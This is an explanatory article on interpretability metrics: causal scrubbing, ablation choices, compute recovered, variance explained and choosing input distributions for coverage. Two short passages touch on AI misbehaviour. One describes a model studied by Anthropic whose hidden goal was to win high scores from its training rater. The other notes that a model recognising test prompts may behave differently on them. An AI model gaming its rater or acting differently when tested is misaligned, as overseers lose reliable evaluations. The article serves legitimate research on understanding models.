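The explanation evidently captures something about how the model tells the strings apart, but 72% is a poor measure of how much. Another of Redwood's experiments gives a better idea of how much support there is for a single claim. When the researchers added the claim that the first check relies on a particular head in the first layer, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. When they replaced that head's output with its output on a random string, the hypothesis still recovered 84%, so the evidence for the head's role is the four-point difference.

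The blog post *Interpretability As A Science* recommends making such comparisons routinely. Researchers who think that part of a model computes a particular function can also try many other functions in its place and see how they score. A score of 88% is impressive if most of the alternatives score 20%, but not if they score 85%.

Buck Shlegeris, also a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote a few months after publication that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the numbers. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail, while still using the causal scrubbing score to search for good explanations. In a later review he still considered the score the most reasonable measure available, but by then he doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of any but toy models.

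### The dispute over zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation can affect two terms in the formula, the baseline loss and the replacement loss. With an autoencoder, it affects only the baseline, so a more damaging ablation raises the score. With a circuit, researchers also ablate the parts outside the circuit to get the replacement loss, and a more damaging ablation there lowers the score. Changing the ablation method can therefore move a circuit's score in either direction.

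Redwood Research prefer resampling because it supplies ordinary values, and because the effect of zero or mean ablation on measured performance can be accidental. Suppose a model predicts quantities, and its answers happen to come out larger when one irrelevant part is held at its average. Mean ablation then improves performance on data where the model usually guesses too low, but worsens it where the model usually guesses too high, which makes the part look important.

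Their other objection is that replacing a part's output with a constant removes variation that the model may rely on. They imagine a model trained with parts randomly switched off. It normally uses parts 1 and 2, but part 3 takes over whenever part 2 outputs zero. If part 2's average output is also zero, both zero and mean ablation activate part 3, and part 2 appears to do nothing. Resampling gives part 2 an ordinary value from a different input, so part 3 stays off and performance drops.

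In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson also see a problem with resampling. They say that ablation does damage by deleting information about the current input, and that it can do further damage by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Resampling can spoof because a value from another prompt may lead the later layers to treat the current prompt as if it were that other one. To measure the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the ablated value with the constant that does the least damage, which they approximate by gradient descent.

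Given a fixed measure of damage, the best constant does no more expected damage than the other three methods. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and resampling uses a different value each time, chosen without regard to the current input. The expected damage from resampling is therefore an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

Li and Janson tested individual attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median part, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, more than four fifths of the typical damage from resampling came from false information, and mean ablation was the least misleading of the three usual methods.

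These ratios can change a score considerably. In the example at the start of this section, the baseline of 12 is 10 nats above the original loss. If that baseline came from zero ablation and the best constant raised the loss by 11.1% as much, the baseline would fall to 3.1 and the score from 98% to 82%. But the 11.1% ratio was measured on single parts on one task, and could be quite different for a whole residual stream.

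The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. Redwood ask whether the model normally uses the information in a part, while Li and Janson ask how well the model could perform without that information. In the example with the backup, Redwood count it as an error to call part 2 unimportant, but on Li and Janson's definition it would be correct, since the model can do nearly as well without part 2. Resampling is therefore better for describing the usual mechanism, and the best constant is better for finding out which parts the model could do without.

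### Average loss or a comparison input by input

The formula compares average losses, so an explanation can get a perfect score even if it lowers the loss on some inputs and raises it on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) examines this with small programs whose workings are known in advance.

One of the first experiments used a program that adds four digits from left to right. The researchers tested all 24 hypotheses about the order of addition. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of zero, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss was higher for hypotheses further from the correct order.

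In another test, the program receives several digits followed by a last number that is either 1 or −1. It adds them all up but then mistakenly adds 2, so its answer is always off by 2. The hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number. This is false, but causal scrubbing does not detect it. Under the hypothesis, the researchers can swap the last number for one from another input, with these results:

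| Last number | Number after the swap | Share of cases | Original error | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | | 2 | 2 |

With shuffled labels, the average error is 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%, of the loss. Averaging the size of the change in each case would have given 1 instead of 0.

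This kind of cancellation can only happen if the model makes errors, because a perfect model can't improve on any input. It therefore matters more for language models, which always have some loss on ordinary text, than for the bracket classifier.

The bracket experiment had a related problem. One version of the hypothesis about the second check recovered 77% of the loss. Redwood then treated some of the information that feeds this check as irrelevant, which should have made the test harder, but the score rose to 81%. The score rose because the head that makes the check reacts to any sign of imbalance, and mixing activations from different strings diluted some misleading signs. Redwood concluded that the improvement was not legitimate and suggested letting an adversary require that certain activations come from the same string.

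*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, which researchers at Redwood had started to do. One commenter on the post proposed going further and comparing the full output distributions, as KL divergence does.

Redwood Research had considered this and preferred average loss, because some of a model's behaviour is noise. A model with random weights does nothing interesting, but an explanation would have to account for all of its behaviour to match its output on every input. In the same discussion, Shlegeris gave a more realistic case, in which a model stores more features than it has room for, as models often do, and the overlap adds small errors that are effectively random. An explanation that leaves out these errors will have a worse KL divergence, but it may still describe the mechanism that makes the model perform well, and so help to predict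 whether the model will do so on new data.

His argument holds for explaining average performance but is weaker for predicting what the model will do on a particular input, where a small error can change a close decision. Allowing a tolerance is a partial compromise, because the explanation then does not have to reproduce every small fluctuation.

A third option is to score a hypothesis by the most damaging set of swaps it allows. In the example with the last number, an adversary would always change −1 to 1 and never the reverse, raising the average error from 2 to 3. This exposes the false hypothesis, but a worst-case score gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is, because one bad swap can determine the result.

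## Why most of the loss can be recovered while much ability is missed

Choosing the baseline and ablation carefully makes the fraction of loss recovered easier to interpret, but loss itself is an uneven measure of ability. For example, guessing uniformly over the vocabulary of the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed gives a loss of 10.83 nats, and the trained model has a loss of 2.71. After only 8% of the computation used to train it, the model's loss was already 3.02, so that first 8% brought 96% of the total improvement.

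On this scale, an explanation could recover 96% of the loss and still predict text no better than the model did early in its training.

### Large early gains and small later ones

Much of the early improvement comes from simple statistics. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the previous n − 1 tokens in its training text. A 3-gram model, for instance, uses counts of the tokens that followed "once upon". The blog post *Dmitry’s Koan* reports that, on a scale starting from an untrained transformer, counts for sequences of up to three or four tokens explain almost all the loss of a large Llama model. Yet the n-gram model has a higher loss than GPT-1, or even a much smaller transformer. The post recommends judging quality on something closer to a logarithmic scale. Its main point is that researchers can interpret a network only to some degree of precision, which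 they should state.

Another researcher guessed that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss relative to a zero-ablation baseline. GPT-2 has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities, so an explanation of GPT-4 with the same score might cover no more of them.

Later abilities have little effect on the loss because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and learning arithmetic raises a model's probability for these answers from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on each answer falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats. On the scale from 10.83 to 2.71, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

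OpenAI's models show how small changes in loss can be. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives their losses on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss then fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the slower rate, the loss would fall by less than 0.09 in four years.

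Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless recommends loss as a common measure of progress across companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Both views are compatible with the small changes in loss, because a lower loss is good evidence that one pretrained model is more capable than another, even though the size of the difference is a poor guide to how much more capable it is.

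As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rise about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. A replacement test on ordinary text may therefore give little information about abilities that come from reinforcement learning.

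Finally, loss depends on confidence as well as on how often a model is right. For example, suppose one model choosing between two options is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8. Its loss is 0.50. A second model is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, so its loss is 0.70. The second model is more accurate but has the higher loss, because a mistake made with more confidence adds more to the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off for perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and so ranks models in the same order. A more confident model gets a better score only if it is also sufficiently more accurate.

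### How often n-gram rules match a model's top choice

Counting how often the most likely next tokens match avoids the problem with confidence, but simple rules can score well on this measure too. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how often rules based on N-gram counts pick the same most likely next token as a transformer.

For each of up to seven preceding tokens, a rule keeps the token, drops it or lets any token take its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training data. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third counts what followed "the" and "dog" with any one token between them. With seven tokens of context, there are 378 different rules.

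Nguyen trained one model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and another on Wikipedia. For each token in held-out text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. For comparison, Nguyen tested a single "back-off" rule, which always uses the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data.

| | TinyStories (160 million parameters) | Wikipedia (1.4 billion parameters) |
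|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each token has the same top token as the model | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Back-off rule has the same top token as the model | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Model's top token is the actual next token | 69.6% | 54.9% |

The figures in the first row are high partly because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's output. Chosen this way, a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each always predicting that token, would score 100% on any model. Nguyen raises this problem and calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because nothing in them determines in advance which rule will apply. The back-off rule makes its predictions in advance, so 56.7% and 43.9% are better estimates of how much of the models' behaviour simple counts cover.

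Nguyen also compared whole probability distributions, to check that the larger sets of rules were not just matching the top token by chance. The distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. On TinyStories, the average distance between the model and the best rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. The longer rules therefore fit better, but on average more than a quarter of the probability would still have to move to different tokens to match the model.

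The match rate also barely changes as models get better. Nguyen trained models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters on TinyStories for the same number of passes through the data. Their losses were 1.43, 1.28 and 1.22, but the best rules matched their top tokens 77.9%, 77.9% and 78.2% of the time.

During training, the model's predictions first moved towards the simple rules. Later they moved away from rules that use four or fewer tokens of context but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. This fits the idea that simple statistics account for much of the early fall in loss. Nguyen expects current models to go well beyond such rules, for instance when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

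### Compute recovered

One way to correct for the uneven scale is to convert the replacement model's loss into training compute. Compute recovered is the share of the original model's training compute at which it had the same loss as the replacement model. To calculate it, researchers:

1. measure the replacement model's loss on held-out text
2. find the point on the original model's training curve where it had that loss
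3. divide the compute used up to that point by the total.

If the replacement model has a loss of 3.02 and the original model reached 3.02 after 8% of its training, compute recovered is 8%.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed judging an autoencoder by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one using the autoencoder's reconstruction. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. When its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on the zero-ablation scale, which makes the missing part look negligible.

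In its announcement *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that the autoencoder did not capture all of the model's behaviour, and suggested that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. Many of the missing features may be rare, in which case each would add very little to the average loss.

Gao and colleagues define the measure by the compute needed to train another model to a similar loss, rather than by a point on the original model's own training curve. A smaller model can often reach a given loss with less compute than a partly trained large model, so the same explanation may get a lower score when researchers compare it with separately trained models.

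### The decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues reported compute recovered for an explanation of nearly a whole model. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed all the weight matrices in its attention heads and MLPs, but not the ones that convert tokens into activations or activations into logits.

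The method writes each matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder. Each piece responds to a single direction in the activations it receives and writes to a single direction in its output. A separate network estimates how important each piece is at each token position, from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on, but one with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere between fully off and fully on, and the output should hardly change.

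During training, the method turns the unimportant pieces down by random amounts and also searches for the amounts that do the most damage. It adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates to keep the outputs close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. It also penalises decompositions that need many pieces on one input, use the same pieces on a large share of inputs, or leave a large remainder.

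The method tests many combinations because pieces can cancel out. Suppose one supposedly unimportant piece raises the logit for "Mary" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Turning both off changes nothing, so the explanation would pass a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together. Turning off only one changes the output a lot, which shows that both matter.

The table gives the results for different treatments of the pieces, all without the remainder. The third column is the fraction of loss recovered, with a uniform guess as the baseline.

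| Treatment of the pieces | Loss | Fraction of loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 97.0% | 11.3% |
| Each piece at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
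| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The fraction of loss recovered stays between 96% and 100%, while compute recovered ranges from 8.0% to 82.4%. Compute recovered is 82.4% when all the pieces are on, which shows only that they add up to nearly the original weights. The average of 205 pieces per token position counts those with an importance above 0, so it corresponds to the 11.8% compute recovered.

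Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for damaging combinations on 128 texts of 512 tokens each. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of the search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A uniform guess can diverge from the original model by at most 10.83 nats. After 160 steps the damaged model was much worse than a uniform guess, so it must have given almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original model.

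This shows that pieces with an importance of 0 can do serious damage in some combinations, so the importance estimates leave out some of what matters. It doesn't show that the original model is unstable, since all its pieces are fully on in normal use. Resistance to such attacks matters partly because researchers hope to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. This is safer if turning an unimportant piece up or down has little effect, however the other unimportant pieces are set. The explanation has at least some of this resistance, since the model's generated text still made some sense after 20 steps of the search.

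The team also replaced the four MLPs with transcoders. For a given number of active parts, the decomposition raised the loss less than the transcoders did. But the usual transcoders are trained to match activations at each layer, whereas the decomposition is trained to match the model's final output. When the team trained both for the same objective, the decomposition was no longer clearly better, although its performance dropped less when the test differed from the training.

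### Objections to compute recovered

Compute recovered is harder to calculate than the fraction of loss recovered. Researchers need either saved results from the original model's training, which many companies don't publish, or a set of smaller models for comparison. Using smaller models also requires precise estimates of how loss falls with compute. Supporters of the measure reply that small models take little compute to train compared with the one under study, and that many model families already include them.

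The percentages are also hard to compare across models. Training curves flatten out, so if a model was trained for a very long time, half the compute may have gone into a tiny reduction in loss. An explanation that missed that reduction would score 50%, while an equally good explanation of a model that stopped training earlier would score higher. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this problem in a note to their comparison with the GPT-4 autoencoder. They consider their 8% to 27% a good result next to its 10%, since they decomposed a whole model and the autoencoder replaced activations at one layer. But the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better, because GPT-4 is also a far more capable model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error.

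Flat curves also make high scores sensitive to small errors. In the table above, an increase in loss of about 0.01 nats lowers compute recovered by 17.6 percentage points. Near the other end, a rise from 2.99 to 3.02 nats lowers it by only 1.4 points.

Another objection is that compute recovered can mislead when used to compare different parts of the same model. Replacing the output of one attention layer usually raises the loss less than replacing an MLP's output, and replacing the residual stream raises it most. A poor explanation of an attention layer could therefore score higher than a good explanation of the residual stream. The reply is that any score based on replacement has this problem, because some parts carry more information than others. Researchers could also rescale the score. If the model recovers 60% of the compute with a layer ablated and 80% with the layer's explanation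 in place, the explanation makes up half of the missing 40%. But rescaling again requires choosing between zero, mean and resampling ablation.

Researchers who only want to rank autoencoders at one place in one model do not need the conversion. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, compares two designs using the same zero-ablation baseline, so the design with the lower loss ranks higher on either scale. The conversion matters when readers want to know how much of the model is still unexplained.

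Two models with the same loss can have different abilities. GPT-4 with an autoencoder in place may lack some simple skills that a model trained with a tenth of the compute has, yet keep some advanced skills which that model never learned. Compute recovered therefore indicates roughly how large the shortfall is, but not which abilities are missing.

*Dmitry's Koan* suggests another use for the training curve. Researchers who find a circuit can repeat the experiment on a copy of the model saved during training, when its loss was at a level they choose. The result indicates how precise an explanation has to be before the circuit matters. In a reply, Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, supports expressing losses as compute or model size. A team could then report, for instance, that its explanation of a new model recovers the performance of a model several generations older. But he questions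 the need to study a weaker copy when the aim is to explain the full model.

### Variance explained and its competing definitions

Researchers can also score an autoencoder without running the later layers of the model, by comparing its reconstructions with the original activations:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared differences over all the numbers in the activation. An autoencoder that always returned the average would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%.

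Heimersheim noticed that people calculate the score in different ways, after a comparison between his own figures and those from the SAEBench benchmark gave nonsensical results. The benchmark divided the error by the squared distance from the average for each activation separately, and then averaged the ratios. An invented example with two activations shows how much this can matter:

| | Squared distance from the average | Squared error | Ratio |
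|---|---|---|---|
| Activation 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Activation 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The formula above gives 1 − 10.5/101, or 90%. Averaging the two ratios instead gives an unexplained share of 30%, or a score of 70%. This second method gives more weight to activations close to the average. A third method calculates the score for each dimension and then averages the scores. If one of two dimensions holds 99% of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces only that one, the formula above gives 99% and the third method gives 50%.

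For the autoencoders that Heimersheim checked, the first two methods gave roughly proportional values for unexplained variance, though the ratio differed between layers. Researchers can use either method to rank autoencoders at the same layer, as long as they use the same one for all of them.

A very simple description can also score highly. Heimersheim sorted the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance in the two layers he tested. Autoencoders often exceed 90%, but they describe each activation with many features, while clustering uses a single cluster. He had once taken high scores as fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of a few features. He now considers the clustering result, from a weekend experiment, neutral on that question. Gao and colleagues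 point out that with an unlimited number of features, an autoencoder could give every activation its own feature and reconstruct it perfectly without revealing any structure.

Variance explained is somewhat related to the model's outputs. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of their autoencoders and kept the number of active features fixed, the model's loss fell steadily as reconstruction error fell. But the relationship depends on the type of autoencoder. At the same reconstruction error, their design gave a lower loss than earlier ones.

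### Massive activations

In models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction dominates the variance because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. MLPs in early layers produce these values, which make later tokens attend heavily to certain tokens, largely regardless of what the text is about.

Delisle and Tan separate the unexplained variance into two parts:

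total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along the main direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

Here w is the main direction's share of the variance. Autoencoders reproduce the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The unexplained share of the variance in the other directions is then about 1/(1 − w) times the overall unexplained share. In the nine models that Delisle and Tan checked, this approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

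For Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor is about 890, so a score of 99.96% can accompany a shortfall of 33% elsewhere. In GPT-2, the main direction holds 97% of the variance, which gives a factor of 33. A score of 99.6% then corresponds to about 87% elsewhere. In Gemma-2-9B, the main direction holds 70% of the variance, and the factor is only 3.3. Scores from different models therefore can't be compared without knowing w.

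Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem in some models. It reduces the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share is still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Massive activations also affect which features seem important. An autoencoder can build the main direction from several features whose other effects cancel out, and many different sets of features can do this. If one feature in the set is removed, the other effects no longer cancel and the model's predictions get worse, so the feature ranks as important even though a second training run would produce a different set. In the models most affected, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

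As a remedy, Delisle and Tan remove the main direction from the activations before training the autoencoder, then add it back to the reconstruction. In the models where that direction dominates, this reduced the rise in loss from inserting the autoencoder by up to 44%, which suggests that the neglected variance matters for these models' predictions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it also reduced the error outside the main direction by about a third, but more than a fifth of the variance there was still unexplained.

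## Choosing the inputs on which coverage is measured

All the scores described so far are averages over some collection of inputs. A different collection can change the score even if the model, the explanation and the formula stay the same. In the earlier example with prose, code and risky requests, coverage falls from 94.3% to 87.9% if half of the inputs are code:

| Inputs | Agreement | Original share | Contribution | New share | Contribution |
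|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 96% | 90% | 86.40 points | 49.9% | 47.90 points |
| Code | 80% | 9.9% | 7.92 points | 50% | 40.00 points |
| Rare risky requests | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01 points | 0.1% | 0.01 points |
| All inputs | | 100% | 94.33% | 100% | 87.91% |

Both figures are correct. The first would suit a company whose customers mostly write letters, and the second would suit one whose customers spend half their time programming.

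### Candidate distributions

| Input distribution | Question that coverage on it answers |
|---|---|
| Training text | How much does the explanation account for when the model predicts the kind of text it learned from? |
| Logged use | How much does it account for in what the model does for its present users? |
| Conversations and agent runs | How much does it account for when the model's input includes its own earlier output? |
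| Task templates | How much does it account for in one narrow task? |
| All possible strings, equally weighted | How much does it account for on an arbitrary input, including gibberish? |

Coverage for autoencoders is usually measured on the language model's training text, but many developers keep that text secret. For example, one model studied in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) was trained on Python code that its developers never released.

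The researchers used CodeParrot, a public collection of code, in its place. As a check, they measured the model's loss on CodeParrot (2.34), English children's stories (3.70) and French Wikipedia (4.50). The lower loss on CodeParrot shows that it is a better substitute than the other two, but another collection of code might be closer still.

Training text can also miss behaviour that mostly appears in conversation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features for harmful requests in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active mainly in dialogues between a user and the assistant. They also studied a model whose hidden goal was to get high scores from the system that rated its answers during training. Features for that system's biases were active in every dialogue between a user and the assistant, whatever the subject. A coverage test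 on books and web pages would give such features little weight.

Task templates give researchers the most control, because researchers know the right answer and can change one word at a time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* lists templates for indirect object identification, such as "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE]". They draw on only eight objects, including a ring, a kiss and a snack. Hardly anyone sends a model such sentences, so coverage on them is evidence about a mechanism but doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour in ordinary use the explanation covers.

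At the other extreme, researchers could give every possible input the same weight. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, call this the "mechanistic distribution". They treat an explanation as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output, and measure its value by how much it reduces uncertainty:

information gained = H(output) − H(output, given the rule's prediction)

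H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and both terms depend on the input distribution. Suppose a model always replies in the language of the question, either English or French. Knowing this rule removes all uncertainty about the language of the reply. That uncertainty is 1 bit per reply if half of the questions are in French, but only 0.29 bits if 5% are.

The mechanistic distribution weights all strings of tokens equally, so an explanation would have to predict the model's output even for long strings of gibberish to do well on it. Holtzman and colleagues consider this closer to the aim of fully reverse-engineering a model. But a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and almost none of them are sentences. An explanation could fail on every sentence anyone has ever written and still have almost 100% coverage, so equal weighting is a poor choice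 for researchers who care about how people use a model.

### Tokens, replies and whole runs

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one input. In most tests based on loss, it is a token position. Researchers take a saved text, give both models the same preceding tokens at each position and compare their predictions. An error at one position does not affect the next, because both models read the saved text throughout.

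When a model writes a reply, however, each token it picks becomes part of its input. If a replacement model has a 96% chance of picking the same token as the original at each position, and its errors are independent, it would reproduce a 20-token reply exactly 44% of the time and a 100-token reply 1.7% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the shares would probably be higher. Two replies can also differ in wording and mean the same thing, so a test on whole replies needs a different tolerance, such as whether both models give the same answer or both refuse.

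The unit also changes the weights. Imagine 900 chats of 100 tokens each and 100 agent runs of 10,000 tokens each. (An agent run is a task in which the model issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next.) If the explanation matches 96% of the tokens in the chats and 80% of those in the agent runs, coverage depends on what the researchers average over:

| Unit | Weight of chats | Weight of agent runs | Coverage |
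|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 8.3% | 91.7% | 81.3% |
| Chat or run | 90% | 10% | 94.4% |

Tokens from the same conversation resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of tokens from separate conversations. A standard approximation is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of tokens, m is the number per conversation and r is the correlation between matches within a conversation. With 100 conversations of 500 tokens and a correlation of 0.05, the 50,000 tokens give as much information as about 1,900 independent ones.

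For agent runs, researchers can replay a saved run and compare the replacement model's choice with the original model's at each step, or they can let the replacement model carry out the task on its own. If the replacement had a 99% chance of matching the original at each step, independently of the other steps, it would match all 200 steps of a run only 13% of the time. After the first difference, its input may include files and error messages that weren't in the original run, which makes later steps hard to compare. Tokens are also often chosen partly at random, so two runs of the original model can differ, and researchers who compare whole runs need to know how often the original model's own runs match.

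### Drawing a sample of real use

To estimate coverage in real use, researchers need a list of all conversations or runs in a stated period. They draw a random sample from the list, run both models on it and average the results. Random selection lets them calculate a margin of error. If they score each of 1,000 conversations as a match or a mismatch and 94% match, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points either way. This margin accounts only for chance in the selection, not for other possible sources of error.

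To protect privacy, a company may leave out users who object, or remove names and addresses from conversations before researchers see them. Removing these details can destroy the behaviour under study. If software replaces every name with the same placeholder, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" becomes "When [NAME] and [NAME] went to the shop, [NAME] gave a drink to", and the model can no longer work out who receives the drink.

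Some users are missing from the logs altogether. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers usually leave no record with its developer, and some business customers do not allow the developer to keep their data. Suppose the logs contain 80% of all use, and coverage on that part is 94%. Coverage over all use could then be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how much of the missing 20% the explanation covers.

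The way people use a model also changes over time. If users gradually moved from prose to code, coverage could fall from 94.3% to 87.9% even though neither the model nor the explanation had changed. Researchers who have recorded agreement for each kind of input can recalculate the average with new weights, but they need new measurements when a new kind of input appears.

Researchers without access to logs often write prompts that imitate real ones. A model that can recognise such prompts as tests may behave differently on them. If it does, high agreement between it and the replacement model on these prompts would show only that the explanation covers the model's behaviour in tests.

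*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes six models trained on a task in which the first token of the prompt determines the method. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. After the other, it has to recall an answer it memorised for that token in training and ignore the rest of the prompt. Circuits found under the same cue shared about 79% of their connections, while circuits found under different cues shared 21%, not far above the 14% expected from their size alone. A circuit found under one cue also worked less well under the other. The models were trained to switch methods, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary models do so. It does show that an explanation can fit well under one cue and poorly under another when the prompts differ by a single token.

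### Anthropic's figure of a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. The figure is a useful warning about the method's limits, but it isn't an estimate of coverage for any population of inputs.

The success rate of about a quarter that Lindsey and colleagues report may not match the rate in real use, mainly because they chose the prompts themselves. Suppose a method works on 45% of short factual questions and 5% of long tasks. A team that tries equal numbers of each will succeed on 25% of its prompts. If only 10% of real inputs are short factual questions and the rest are long tasks, the success rate in real use would be 9%. Without knowing how the chosen prompts compare with real use, readers can't tell whether a quarter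 is too high or too low.

"Satisfying insight" is also a judgement about what the researchers learned, and it doesn't specify how closely the explanation has to match the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in their successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph could therefore count as a success for revealing one interesting step, such as the model choosing a rhyme before it writes the line. They found such planning in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or their method may have missed the relevant features.

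Lindsey and colleagues call their published examples existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". An existence proof needs only one good case, so a biased sample is reasonable for their purpose. To estimate the share of prompts on which their method succeeds, they would have had to draw prompts at random from a defined population and decide beforehand what counts as success. With 400 such prompts and a success rate of 25%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

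### Circuits on changed prompts

An explanation that covers one set of inputs may still hold on others. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this with the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inserted "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the giving of the drink, which repeats the second name. According to the usual account, the model outputs the name that appears only once. Both names now appear twice, so the model should fail by this account, but it still gives "Mary" odds of about 8 to 1 over "John".

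The circuit did even better than the model:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The high scores come from the test itself, in which Nainani and colleagues mean-ablate every path outside the circuit. The heads that detect repeated names can then receive information only from the second "John", whereas in the full model they also receive it from the later occurrences of "Mary". The ablation removes the competition between the two names, which leads the circuit to the right answer.

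When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed prompts, they found all the original heads and some added connections. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original. So the circuit's parts carried over well, but its score and the usual account of how it works did not.

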